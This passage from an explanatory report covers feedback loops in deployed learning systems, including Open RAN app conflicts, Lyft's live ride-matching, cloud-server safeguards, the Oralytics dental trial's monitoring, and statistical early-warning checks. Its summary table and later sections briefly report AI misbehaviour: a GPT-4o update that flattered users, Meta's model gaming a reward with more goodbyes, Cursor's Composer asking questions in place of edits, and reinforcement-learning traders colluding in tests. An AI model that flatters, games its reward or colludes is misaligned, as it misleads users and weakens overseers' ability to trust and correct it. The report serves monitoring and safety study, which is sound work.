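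Giving one app priority has limited benefits. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated 19 base stations with a load-balancing app and an app designed to prevent needless handovers. Prioritising the handover app cut handovers by over 7% but increased blocked calls, while prioritising the load balancer cut blocked calls by over 7% but increased handovers. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) describes a similar simulation, in which prioritising the handover app reduced ping-pong handovers only from 3,371 to 3,273. These still made up 60% of all handovers, so either the conflict caused few of them or the priority rule did little to resolve it.

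Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, produced conflicts between apps on real equipment, with one 5G cell and five phones. One app divided the cell's capacity among three groups of phones and revised the split about every four seconds. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one phone in each group, so the guarantees totalled 120%. In 17 minutes, the researchers' detector logged 147 cases of a guarantee exceeding its group's share, 49 of the combined guarantees exceeding the cell's capacity, and 11 of a group's share changing back and forth.

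The first two figures are weak evidence of how often real apps would conflict. The researchers deliberately set an impossible demand, which kept the apps in conflict essentially all the time. The detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so it could log at most about 51 cases per group.

Sinha and colleagues also avoided a loop that is easy to create by accident. Their app cuts a group's share by a quarter if the group uses less than half of it. Suppose a group with a 33% share uses 15% of the cell, which is 45% of its share. The app cuts the share to about 25%. If the app then compared usage with the new share, the group would appear to be using 61% of it, so the app would restore the old share. It would then measure 45% again and repeat the cut. The researchers prevented this by always comparing usage with the original share. The 11 remaining oscillations probably reflect real jumps in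 traffic, which were large on the test network.

Both of Sinha and colleagues' apps followed fixed rules, so this kind of conflict can arise without learning. Prediction may even help. *AI-Driven Multi-Modal Adaptive Handover Control Optimization for O-RAN* (2026) reports another simulation, in which two Open RAN schemes had ping-pong rates of 11–13%, while a cautious fixed rule produced no ping-ponging. A learned method that predicted where each user was heading also produced none, and it switched users more readily than the fixed rule.

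An operator may not need to resolve every conflict. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a filter that, in simulation, intervened in 20% of conflicts, postponed a decision on 67% and allowed the rest. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of intervening in every conflict. But if the postponed conflicts contributed nothing, the filter's total benefit would be only about 77% of that from intervening every time, because it made only a fifth as many interventions.

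### Lyft's live-learning system

Ride matching has moved beyond simulation. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the system that Lyft introduced in 2021, which they call the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn in real time. Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and finds the set of matches with the highest total score. RL supplies the scores. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, the score of a match is

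fare + value of the destination − value of the driver's current location

where the value of a place is how much a driver there can expect to earn from then on. Suppose a driver is in a suburb worth $20. A $15 trip to the city centre, worth $30, scores 15 + 30 − 20 = 25. A $20 trip to the outskirts, worth $8, scores only 8. The system prefers the cheaper trip because it puts the driver in a better place.

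The system therefore relocates the drivers it will later match. Suppose it sends too many to the city centre. They wait longer for riders, and the algorithm treats every four seconds of waiting as a trip that pays nothing, which lowers the value it assigns to the centre. It then scores trips to the centre lower, so fewer drivers go there. Updating the values during live operation dampens this loop. If the values were fixed, the system could keep sending drivers to a place that already had too many. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system that retrains periodically instead, so a similar correction might not happen until the next version.

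Lyft also wanted to weaken a feedback loop that exists without any learning. When few drivers are free, the nearest one may be far away. Long pickups keep drivers busy, which leaves fewer free and makes the next pickups longer. Economists call this a wild goose chase. If each trip takes 15 minutes, a driver can complete 3.3 rides an hour with 3-minute pickups but only 2.2 with 12-minute pickups.

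### Switchback tests

Lyft could not test the system by giving it to half of its riders, because the drivers it relocated would also have served the other half. Instead, it ran a switchback experiment, turning RL on and off for a whole region at a time. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, Lyft randomly chooses whether RL is on or off in one period, then uses the opposite setting in the next. It reverses the schedule the following week, so that each time slot, such as Monday at 8 a.m., occurs once with RL and once without.

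Drivers take time to move around a city, and most measures took two to three hours to stabilise after Lyft switched on RL. Lyft therefore needed test periods of more than four hours, and it discarded the data around each switch. This made the experiment much longer, because a week has 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour ones.

With RL, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, riders' cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. Nearly all of the paper's authors worked for Lyft, and the revenue figure is an extrapolation, but random switching across most of Lyft's markets is good evidence that the service improved in the short run.

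Switchbacks are much worse at detecting slow effects. If RL made some drivers quit over several months, they would be missing from the periods without RL too, so the comparison would show no difference. Keeping a few whole cities on the old system for a year could reveal this. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers gained earning opportunities, but their table of results has no figure for drivers' earnings. It also has no breakdown by neighbourhood, which would show whether people travelling to places like the $8 outskirts now wait longer.

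Lyft's main safeguard was to use a simple, readable map of values instead of a deep neural network, which it considered too opaque to run such a critical service in real time. Learning changes only the scores of possible matches, and a conventional optimiser then chooses among those permitted. Lyft also used simulators, which was wise because an early version overlooked some details of the business and often recommended poor matches. The paper describes no alarm or automatic fallback for the system once it was in service.

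### Safeguards on cloud servers

Microsoft researchers describe a more complete set of runtime safeguards in *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022), a framework for programs that learn live on individual cloud servers. One of their test programs uses Q-learning to decide every second whether to run a customer's processors above their normal speed, which helps some workloads and wastes power on others. The program cannot measure how well the customer's software is running, so it uses instructions per second as a proxy.

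| Possible failure | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty measurements | Is each reading within its possible range? | Discard the reading |
| A bad policy | Has extra speed earned too little reward over the last 10 seconds? | Use normal speed by default and keep learning |
| A stalled learner | Has a valid decision arrived within 5 seconds? | Return to normal speed |
| Harm that other checks miss | Have the processors done little useful work over the last 100 seconds? | Return to normal speed |
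| A crash or other misbehaviour | An engineer decides | A clean-up command stops the program and restores the server |

Learning and control run separately, so control continues if learning stalls. A program that fails the policy check still occasionally tries other speeds at random, which gives it a chance to recover. The Q-learning investors that abandoned a healthy fund had very few such chances.

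The 100-second check triggers only when the system does little useful work for about 90 of those seconds, and it releases after about 10 busy seconds. That is suitable when the main harm is wasted electricity. An operator whose faults spread within seconds would want an alarm that triggers quickly and releases slowly.

In one induced failure, power use rose by 18% with the safeguards and by 268% without them. These were experiments, and the paper does not document a rollout on Microsoft's cloud. The checks look at one program at a time. Two programs that undid each other's work, like the load balancers, could pass every check unless the conflict affected something that a check measures.

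### Limits on cooling systems

Google's data-centre cooling system, a famous example of machine learning controlling physical equipment, may not use RL. In 2016 Google reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%, but critics faulted the figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the system as confirmed RL because it may have used predictive control, in which software models how the equipment will respond and plans ahead. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller for a large data centre that learned its model through random exploration within safe limits.

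Google and DeepMind did use RL in later live trials at two other sites, with the building-controls company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to the economics survey, the system had limits on both its actions and later sensor readings. Limits on actions, such as a minimum water temperature setting, are easy to guarantee because the software never issues a forbidden command. Limits on later sensor readings, such as a room's temperature an hour later, depend on a prediction that may be wrong.

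Limiting actions can reduce a harmful loop without stopping it. If each of the two load balancers could move at most 20 users per round, the gap would fall from 100 to 20 in the first round and then swing between −20 and +20. The limit cuts the swings to a fifth of their size, but each load balancer still needs information about the other to stop them.

### Looking for learned controllers in outages

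None of these studies links a real network outage to a learned controller. But they are experiments and companies' accounts of their own systems, not surveys of outage reports, so they don't rule out that such outages have happened.

An investigator would need to know what a learned controller did, not only that it was running at the time. Adamczyk and Kliks propose that the Open RAN controller record every command with its time, the app that sent it, its target, the parameters it changed and how long it was meant to last. This log would show whether two apps had been reversing each other's changes. To tell whether learning had contributed, the investigator would also need each app's update history, as with the trading programs.

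## A dental-health trial that monitored its learning algorithm in real time

The researchers who built Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, kept records of this kind throughout a clinical trial. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, each of whom took part for 70 days. An RL algorithm decided when to send each prompt and updated its policy every week from the participants' brushing. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that monitored the algorithm. The system caught several software faults but had few ways to detect a harmful loop when the software was working as designed.

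### Two decisions a day

Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Every morning and evening, an hour before the participant's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or news of a gift. It took into account the time of day, the participant's brushing and prompts over the past week, and whether the participant had opened the app the day before.

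*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm estimated how much a prompt would improve the next brushing session, converted that estimate into a probability that was always between 20% and 80%, and sent the prompt with that probability. With a confident estimate of no improvement, the algorithm still sent a prompt about 30% of the time. A confident estimate of five extra seconds raised that to about two-thirds.

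The algorithm updated its estimates every Sunday at 4:04 a.m. using all participants' data. Participants shared one policy because 140 decisions per person is very little to learn from. The benefit of sharing was small in simulations based on the trial's data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds with a shared policy and 69.4 with separate ones.

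### A penalty for too many prompts

The reward counted the seconds a person brushed, minus any spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. If the algorithm had sent a prompt, the reward also included a penalty that depended on the past week.

| Average brushing quality | Share of decisions that led to a prompt | Penalty for another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Above 111 seconds | Up to 50% | 0 |
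| Above 111 seconds | 50–80% | 80 seconds |
| Above 111 seconds | Over 80% | 120 seconds |
| 111 seconds or less | Up to 80% | 0 |
| 111 seconds or less | Over 80% | 40 seconds |

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains why the penalty was necessary. Oralytics uses a bandit algorithm, a simple form of RL that considers only the immediate reward. Too many prompts can annoy people or lead them to ignore later ones, but a bandit can't learn that today's prompt will make next week's less effective. The penalty roughly accounts for that delayed effect.

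Its size was partly guesswork. The researchers first set both components at 100 seconds, then reduced them to 80 and 40 after a pilot with nine people, in which those who had recently received more prompts brushed for longer. The pilot data also suggested that a prompt could make the next session worse. The researchers called this nonsensical, and their later simulator rules it out. They may well have been right, since the pilot was so small, but a simulator built on that assumption can't show what would happen if they were wrong. The live algorithm, however, would lower the probability of a prompt if there were signs of a negative effect, according to the trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*.

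The 80-second penalty probably applied rarely. For three-quarters of the trial's data, the recent brushing average was at most about 100 seconds and the recent share of prompts was at most about 45%, both below the thresholds.

### How disengagement could feed back into learning

Suppose the algorithm estimates that prompts work and sends more of them. If people then tire of them and stop responding, the next update will estimate a smaller effect and the algorithm will send fewer, which dampens the loop. But because everyone shares a policy, it will also send fewer to people who still find them useful. The 20% minimum at least ensures that it keeps sending some prompts, so later updates can detect if they start working again.

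A second loop came from how phones received instructions. The app could collect new decisions only when the participant opened it, so each morning the algorithm produced a schedule for the rest of the 70 days. That way, someone who never opened the app again would still get prompts. The algorithm used the person's last known brushing record to set the first two weeks of the schedule, and a fixed 50% probability of sending each prompt after that.

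This means that someone who had lost interest in the app could get more prompts than the policy would have chosen. At 50%, a person gets about seven prompts a week, compared with about four at the 30% that the algorithm uses when it expects no benefit. If the extra prompts keep the person away, the phone never receives a better schedule. Staff could interrupt this loop because they texted anyone who hadn't opened the app for five days, phoned if another five days passed, and paid participants to attend a meeting on day 30, where staff could ask them to open it.

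### Grades of severity and fallbacks

Trella and colleagues use the term algorithm fidelity for an algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and keep the trial's data scientifically useful. They sort problems into three grades:

- Red problems threaten either of those aims, for example when a participant gets far too many prompts or the database fails to save a decision. They need immediate attention.
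- Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, for example when brushing data arrive in the wrong format. Engineers have more time to fix these because a fallback takes over.
- Green problems need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

The software emailed the algorithm's engineers when it detected a problem, and clinical staff looked at a dashboard every day. The 2024 paper describes automatic emails for red problems too, but a follow-up, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), explains that staff checked for them by hand because the developers were short of time.

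The system had three fallbacks. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it used the last one it had received. If the algorithm could not produce a schedule, the system chose each prompt with 50% probability. If data were missing or malformed, the system stored the record but left it out of the weekly update, so bad data could not change the policy. Under the 2026 guidelines, if a whole update fails, the system should also keep the previous policy until the next update.

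Random prompts are a sensible fallback here because neither sending nor withholding a toothbrushing reminder is likely to hurt anyone. A trading program or an insulin pump would need a different fallback. Random prompts also keep the data useful, since analysts know the exact probability that a reminder would be sent at each decision.

### What went wrong during the trial

The deployment report by Trella and colleagues lists every fault that triggered a fallback.

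| Dates | Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Random prompts |
| 16–17 November | Algorithm's server went down | 23 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 17 November | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Random prompts |
| 25–30 November | App data did not arrive | 1 | Data left out of update |
| 15–16 December | App data did not arrive | 1 | Data left out of update |
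| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm's server went down | 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 21 February | Algorithm could not read its database | 5 | Random prompts |

Together these faults affected 109 of 5,530 participant-days, or about 2%. The monitoring software detected all of them, and the fallbacks kept prompts available, though the prompts were less personal. One cause was easy to miss in a small pilot because it arose as more people joined, when the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a per-minute limit and it began receiving empty replies. The engineers fixed this by making the requests more efficient.

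Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled, a problem the automatic checks on the algorithm had not detected. The algorithm was working, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones had not waited long enough for them and had sent some participants blank schedules. Engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. The researchers graded the incident green, apparently because the algorithm was not at fault, even though it was the only known failure that left people without prompts.

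In the other incident, an engineering fault saved the records of seven participants incorrectly, which made them unusable, so the researchers analysed only the other 72. The fault therefore removed 9% of the participants, whereas all the faults in the table affected 2% of participant-days. Trella and colleagues do not explain which component failed or when anyone noticed. By their own definition, this loss belongs in the red category, yet they report no red problems caused by the algorithm. Whether the algorithm caused a fault matters when deciding which team should fix it, but the loss of data is just as bad for participants and analysts either way.

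The follow-up paper also covers MiWaves, a 2024 trial with 122 participants that tested an app to reduce cannabis use. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's records were not updated to match. The system then gave some people decisions meant for others. Engineers fixed the problem within a day. Later, the trial's cloud computer ran out of memory and crashed twice, so the team added an early warning for low memory. When memory ran low once more during the trial, the warning gave the engineers time to add capacity.

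### Which checks would detect a harmful loop?

Trella and colleagues say that their checks on learning cover technological failures such as malformed data. The checks exclude distribution shift and poor starting assumptions, which are closer to the problems that feedback loops cause.

| Check | Software fault it could reveal | Loop it could reveal in working software |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrive in the right format | Broken connection or malformed record | None |
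| The database saves each decision | Storage failure | None |
| Probabilities stay between 20% and 80% | Calculation error | None, since the policy cannot leave this range |
| A participant's weekly prompts are neither 0 nor 14 | Blank or stuck schedule | Only the most extreme cases |
| The participant still opens the app | Broken app | Disengagement, whatever the cause |

The limit on weekly prompts is the only rule-based check on what the algorithm does to people, and it is very loose. Someone who received 13 of a possible 14 prompts would not trigger it. It should also produce occasional false alarms, because it covers any seven consecutive days. If each decision has a one-in-three chance of leading to a prompt, as the trial's data roughly suggest, about ten of the 79 participants would by chance go seven days in a row without a prompt at some point in the trial. Staff reported no such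 cases, which is unlikely to be luck, so checking by hand may well have missed some. MiWaves automated this check and set tighter limits, at 80% of decisions.

MiWaves rewarded engagement with the app on the assumption that people who used the app more would use less cannabis. None of these checks tests that assumption. The team already collected reports of cannabis use, so it could have tracked whether cannabis use fell as engagement rose.

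Oralytics had the data for a better check, because the algorithm always left some decisions to chance. Researchers can compare brushing after a prompt with brushing when the algorithm happened not to send one, and see whether the difference shrinks the longer people are in the trial. A shrinking difference would suggest that people were tiring of prompts, even if all the software was working correctly.

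Brushing time varies a lot, which makes changes in the effect of prompts hard to detect. A typical participant's sessions have a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, partly because people skipped nearly half of them. With 24 participants and prompts at a third of decisions, one week's data would measure the effect of a prompt only to within about 14 seconds either way, too imprecise to detect a fall from ten seconds to five. The whole trial's data would narrow the margin to under three seconds, but only after the trial had ended. A product with 24,000 users could measure the same effect to within half a second every week.

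After the trial, the researchers tested for one kind of error, in which an algorithm appears to have learned something but has only responded to noise. They simulated the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no effect in a given situation, then compared the results with what the real algorithm had learned. The comparison supported a real benefit from evening prompts for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The apparent benefit of morning prompts for a similar group who had received more prompts was probably due to chance. A team could run this test after each update, before the new policy reaches anyone, although the test would depend on a realistic simulator.

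### What would work outside a trial

The fallbacks and the recording of every probability would be easy to add to most products. Microsoft's safeguards for cloud servers, described earlier, use similar fallbacks. Follow-up by staff is harder to copy. Oralytics had only a few dozen participants at a time, and they had consented to the trial, so staff could phone those who stopped opening the app. A company with a million users would have to automate that response, and its messages could become part of the same feedback loop.

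A trial also has a fixed protocol. The researchers registered the algorithm in advance and avoided changing its design, so its records from October and February are comparable. A company that changes its reward every month would find it harder to tell whether a change in its records came from users or from the software.

A company could keep a permanent holdback group, which Oralytics lacked. Because everyone in the trial had the app, comparing individual decisions could show whether a prompt helped at that moment, but not whether ten weeks of prompts improved people's brushing overall. A follow-up trial may help to answer that. It has two groups, both of which use an electronic toothbrush for 19 weeks, according to the trial directory Tundra Space. Its RL system is listed in another directory, MedPath, as adjusting the timing, frequency and content of prompts, which gives it more ways to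 affect people than Oralytics had. But isolating the effect of learning would require a group whose prompts followed a fixed schedule.

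## What the cases have in common, and which measurements would give early warning

These cases lacked several comparisons, including a group with a fixed schedule. The table applies the four attribution questions to each main case and also lists how long one trip round the loop takes, what changed first and who could have seen it. In the table, "Tests" means simulations and test equipment.

| Case | RL? | Learning live? | Harm in the world? | Loop shown to cause it? | One trip takes | First visible sign | Who could see it |
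|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes | Largely | Seconds to a minute | Few offers to buy despite high volume | The exchange |
| Citigroup error, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | Unknown | An enormous order | Citigroup |
| False tariff post, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Brief price swing | No | Seconds to minutes | Prices moving on an unconfirmed post | Anyone |
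| Crypto crash, 2025 | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Largely | Seconds to minutes | Many positions close to forced sale | The exchanges |
| Colluding traders | Yes | Yes | Tests only | Yes, in tests | One trading period | Smaller orders | The researchers |
| Run on a fund | Yes | Yes | Tests only | Partly | One round | Withdrawals from a healthy fund | The researchers |
| German fuel prices | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Largely | Minutes to hours | Faster matching of price cuts | Anyone with the public data |
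| YouTube | Yes | In batches | Some exposure to extremist videos | No | About a day | None established | YouTube |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | No, retraining | Mild; graver harm disputed | No | Weeks to months | Testers' unease about tone | OpenAI |
| Meta's hearts | Yes | No | Mild | Only the reward's effect | One training round | More goodbyes | Meta |
| Cursor's Composer | Yes | In batches | Mild | Yes | Five hours | Fewer edits | Cursor |
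| Learned internet senders | Yes | Mostly no | Tests only | Partly | Under a second | Unequal shares of a link | The link's operator |
| Open RAN apps | Mostly no | Mostly no | Tests only | Yes, in tests | Milliseconds to seconds | Settings that keep reversing | The network operator |
| Lyft | Yes | Yes | None reported | – | Seconds to hours | Longer waits in some areas | Lyft |
| Oralytics | Yes | Weekly | Lost data, not from a loop | No | A week | Unopened apps | Trial staff |

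Composer is the only deployed system here for which the answer to all four questions is yes, and the harm was that programmers got questions when they wanted edits. Fixed rules can explain the most expensive failures, the crashes of 2010 and 2025. The most serious harm was to some of ChatGPT's users, and the evidence on its cause is some of the weakest.

### Fast markets, slow habits and clashing agents

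The market crashes unfolded within minutes or hours, and people noticed them without needing a statistic but lacked time to respond. All the traders in such a loop react to a shared price, but only the exchange has a record of every order. A single firm's records would look much like those from any other afternoon of poor trading.

Feedback loops that involve people's habits usually leave engineers time to intervene, but they are harder to notice because the operator's main metrics often improve. Users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering model, and time spent on YouTube could rise whether the recommender had found people's tastes or changed them. Detecting this harm requires a comparison with something the policy did not influence.

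Each load balancer would have passed if tested on its own, and the fuel stations' software might have too. The harm comes from how the systems respond to one another, so detecting it requires monitoring at least two of them at once. This is easy for fuel because the prices are public, but on a mobile network the operator has to log every app's commands.

Some cases combine a fast loop with slow harm. German fuel stations responded to each other's price cuts within minutes or hours, but margins took about a year to rise, so monitoring only the first few weeks would have shown a fast loop and no harm.

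### Proxy reward against an independent outcome

The most direct measurement compares the proxy reward with an outcome not used in training. Plotting the two in the legal-reasoning experiment described earlier would have shown them diverging.

Outside an experiment, the independent outcome usually comes from a survey or another slow source. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users say it helped them, and a new version lowers this to 67%. Detecting the fall with 80% probability, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, requires about 3,750 answers per version. At 500 answers a day per version, collecting them takes seven and a half working days, longer than the GPT-4o update was in use.

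Averages also hide harm to a few people. If the new version lowers that figure by 50 points for 2% of users and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by one point, and detecting that drop takes over 33,000 answers per version. Separate figures for groups that may be at risk would help, if the company knows which groups to look at.

An outcome measure can also stop being an independent check. A company that compares dozens of versions of a system and keeps those with the best survey results is optimising for the survey, even if it never uses the survey in training. One precaution is to keep a second measure for occasional audits and not use it to choose between versions.

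### Holdback groups and how they become contaminated

When Twitter began to rank its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first. This holdback group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used it to measure what the ranking promoted. In Canada, the ranking increased the combined reach of Conservative legislators' posts by 167% and of Liberals' posts by 43%.

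A holdback group doesn't have to be this large, but small changes will be hard to detect in a product with few users. If half of users do something each week, such as watch the news, a group of 10,000 can reveal changes as small as about 1.4 percentage points. A group of 100, which is 1% of a product with 10,000 users, can reveal only changes of about 14 points or more.

Twitter's holdback group was not fully isolated, because its members still saw posts that other users had found through ranking and then shared. Huszár and colleagues say their figures therefore probably understate the effect. For example, if ranking makes ordinary users 10 percentage points more likely to see a post, and sharing makes the holdback group 4 points more likely to see it, the measured difference is only 6 points. If journalists respond to the ranking by writing more clickbait, both groups see it, and comparing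 them may not reveal the increase. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study changed partly because of the experiment.

Shared training data can bias an A/B test even if users never interact. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed a test in which a large recommender promoted newly published content in some countries and not in others. Among the control countries, engagement with this content was higher where past viewing had overlapped more with viewing in the treated countries. Both versions learned from the same data, so data the new version collected in one country influenced recommendations in another.

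This kind of contamination can make the worse algorithm score higher in a comparison. Suppose 50% of users click on one video and 60% on another. An algorithm that never explores settles on the worse video half the time, so on its own it averages 55%. A second algorithm picks at random a tenth of the time and averages 59.5%. If they share data, the first learns from the second which video is better and always shows it, so it averages 60%. If the company then switches everyone to the first algorithm, the average falls to 55% with the next such pair of videos.

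Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that in their model this reversal can happen when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it explores too much. As an easy check, they suggest that the company move users to the apparent winner in stages. If overall results get worse as the winner's share grows, the comparison was probably wrong.

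Training each version only on its own users' data removes this leak, but a small group then gets a poorly trained model. Brennan and colleagues describe a workaround that compares two groups of equal size and leaves everyone else out of the analysis. They also simulated assigning each cluster of similar users to a single version, which reduces contamination if the clusters have little in common. Where users compete for the same drivers or road space, a company can withhold the new version from whole cities or run switchback tests like Lyft's.

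A frozen policy in the holdback group cannot learn from the other group's data, but it becomes outdated. After a year, people may prefer the new recommender only because the old one handles new videos badly. Showing both groups the same random selection of videos and comparing their choices, as suggested earlier for YouTube, would separate a change in users from a difference in the quality of the recommendations.

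### Actions that line up across agents

Many small agents can do harm together if they act in the same direction. Suppose n agents each buy or sell an amount with standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their total is

nσ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the orders of 55 independent agents each have a standard deviation of σ, their total has a standard deviation of 7.4σ. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of agents raises this to 18.8σ, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 39σ. An exchange could track this by dividing the variance of the total by the sum of the individual variances, which gives 1 for independent agents and 6.4 at a correlation of 0.1. The exchange would need to know which account placed each order, but not how anyone's program works.

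A high ratio doesn't prove that the agents are reacting to one another, since they may all be responding to the same news. A low ratio is only weak evidence of safety, because agents that behave independently on calm days can all hit their loss limits at the same time on a bad day.

The measure would also have missed the hot-potato trading of 6 May 2010. High-frequency traders were selling to each other, so their trades largely cancelled out. A better measure there is their trading volume divided by the net change in their combined holding. From the regulators' figures, this ratio was about 70 in the four minutes from 2:41 and about 135 in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13. The regulators gave no normal value for comparison, and high-frequency traders always trade far more than they keep, so it's unclear whether 135 should have triggered an alarm.

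### Small nudges that reveal loop gain

Today's predictions and tomorrow's are usually similar, whether or not one influences the other. To test for influence, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The random number is unrelated to anything else, so if it is correlated with the next prediction, there must be a feedback loop.

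In the video app, for example, an engineer could slightly raise or lower each user's score for football at random. If users whose scores went up by 1 have scores the next day that are 0.3 higher than they would otherwise have been, the loop gain is 0.3. In general, the estimate is

gain = covariance of the nudge and the next prediction ÷ variance of the nudge

and its standard error is roughly the natural variation in the next prediction, divided by the size of the nudges and by the square root of the number of examples. If the nudges are a tenth as large as the natural variation, measuring the gain to within 0.05 either way takes about 154,000 examples. If they are half as large, it takes about 6,100, but users get noticeably worse predictions. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) discusses the same trade-off.

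An engineer can make the estimate with fewer examples by using today's prediction to account for variation in tomorrow's, because only the unexplained variation adds noise. If today's prediction explains 90% of the variation in tomorrow's, the estimate needs 15,400 examples instead of 154,000.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on search-engine logs to which they had added artificial feedback. It recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the artificial rules violated one of the method's assumptions. They chose this system because engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and feared that doing so would create a feedback loop. The test shows that the method can work on realistic data, but not that it has caught a harmful loop in a live system.

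RL systems that explore already make random nudges, so their operators may only need to record them. Oralytics recorded them for every prompt. The method works less well in markets, because a firm would measure only its own gain, not the combined gain. Small nudges also cannot reveal a threshold that only a large shock would cross, such as the price at which exchanges begin forced sales. To detect an effect that takes months to develop, the engineer has to follow the same users for that long.

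### Drift from a reference policy

An operator can keep an old version of a policy, run it on the same inputs as the current one and measure how differently they act. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p·ln(p/q)

where p is the current probability of each action, q is the old one, and the sum covers all the actions. D is zero if nothing has changed. This needs no users' ratings, and a few thousand stored inputs are often enough.

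D measures the amount of change, not whether the change matters. If a chatbot raises its use of a particular greeting from 50% to 60% of replies, D is 0.020. When Meta's model raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, that change alone gave a D of 0.017. An alarm based on D would rank the greeting change as slightly more serious. An operator therefore also needs to track specific behaviours, such as goodbyes, edits or agreement with false statements.

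The baseline for comparison can be very simple. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares what Twitter's ranking showed users with what a chronological timeline would have shown them. Elon Musk's account gained much more from ranking than any other.

Drift measures give no warning when the policy is frozen. The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 followed the same rule throughout, so its D would have been zero. Drift measures can also miss a recommender's effect on its users. If both versions of the recommender receive a viewing history that is already full of football, both will recommend football and appear to agree.

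### Rising variance and autocorrelation

As a system approaches a tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small shocks. Ecologists and climate scientists call this critical slowing down and look for it as a general sign that a system is losing stability. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, illustrate it with a ball in a hollow. The ball rolls back more slowly as the hollow gets shallower.

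The loop equation suggests monitoring the autocorrelation and variance of the readings. If a random shock arrives on every trip round the loop, the correlation between each reading and the next (lag-1 autocorrelation) equals the loop gain g, and the variance of the readings is 1/(1 − g²) times that of the shocks.

| Gain g | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to the shocks | Trips for a disturbance to halve |
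|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 | 69 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |

This method needs only a record of one quantity and no experiment. But variance also rises if the shocks get bigger, and autocorrelation also rises if the shocks come in runs. As the last row shows, a loop that overcorrects, like the two load balancers, pushes autocorrelation towards −1, so an alarm triggered only by a rise would miss it.

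The evidence from stock markets is mixed. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found that variance rose before major crashes in US and European markets, but autocorrelation did not. They suggest that the shocks had grown and the markets had not approached a tipping point. In 115 years of daily data for the Dow Jones index, they found 16 periods of strongly rising variance. Nine came a few months to five years before a crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms.

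Diks and colleagues did find critical slowing down before the crash of October 1987, but their results for 1997, 2000 and 2008 were mixed or insignificant. The two teams disagree about 1987 even though both examined US share indices, probably in part because they chose different settings, such as how long a period each statistic covered. An operator would have to choose those settings before knowing whether a crash was coming.

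Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, tried 39 combinations of settings on each of seven crashes in bitcoin futures. Before five of them, the autocorrelation of the price rose significantly in 67–85% of the combinations. Before the other two, both set off by sudden tariff news, it rose significantly in only 3% and 10%. One of those two was the record crash of October 2025. Variance rose before most of the crashes, but it also rises too often in ordinary periods to be a useful warning.

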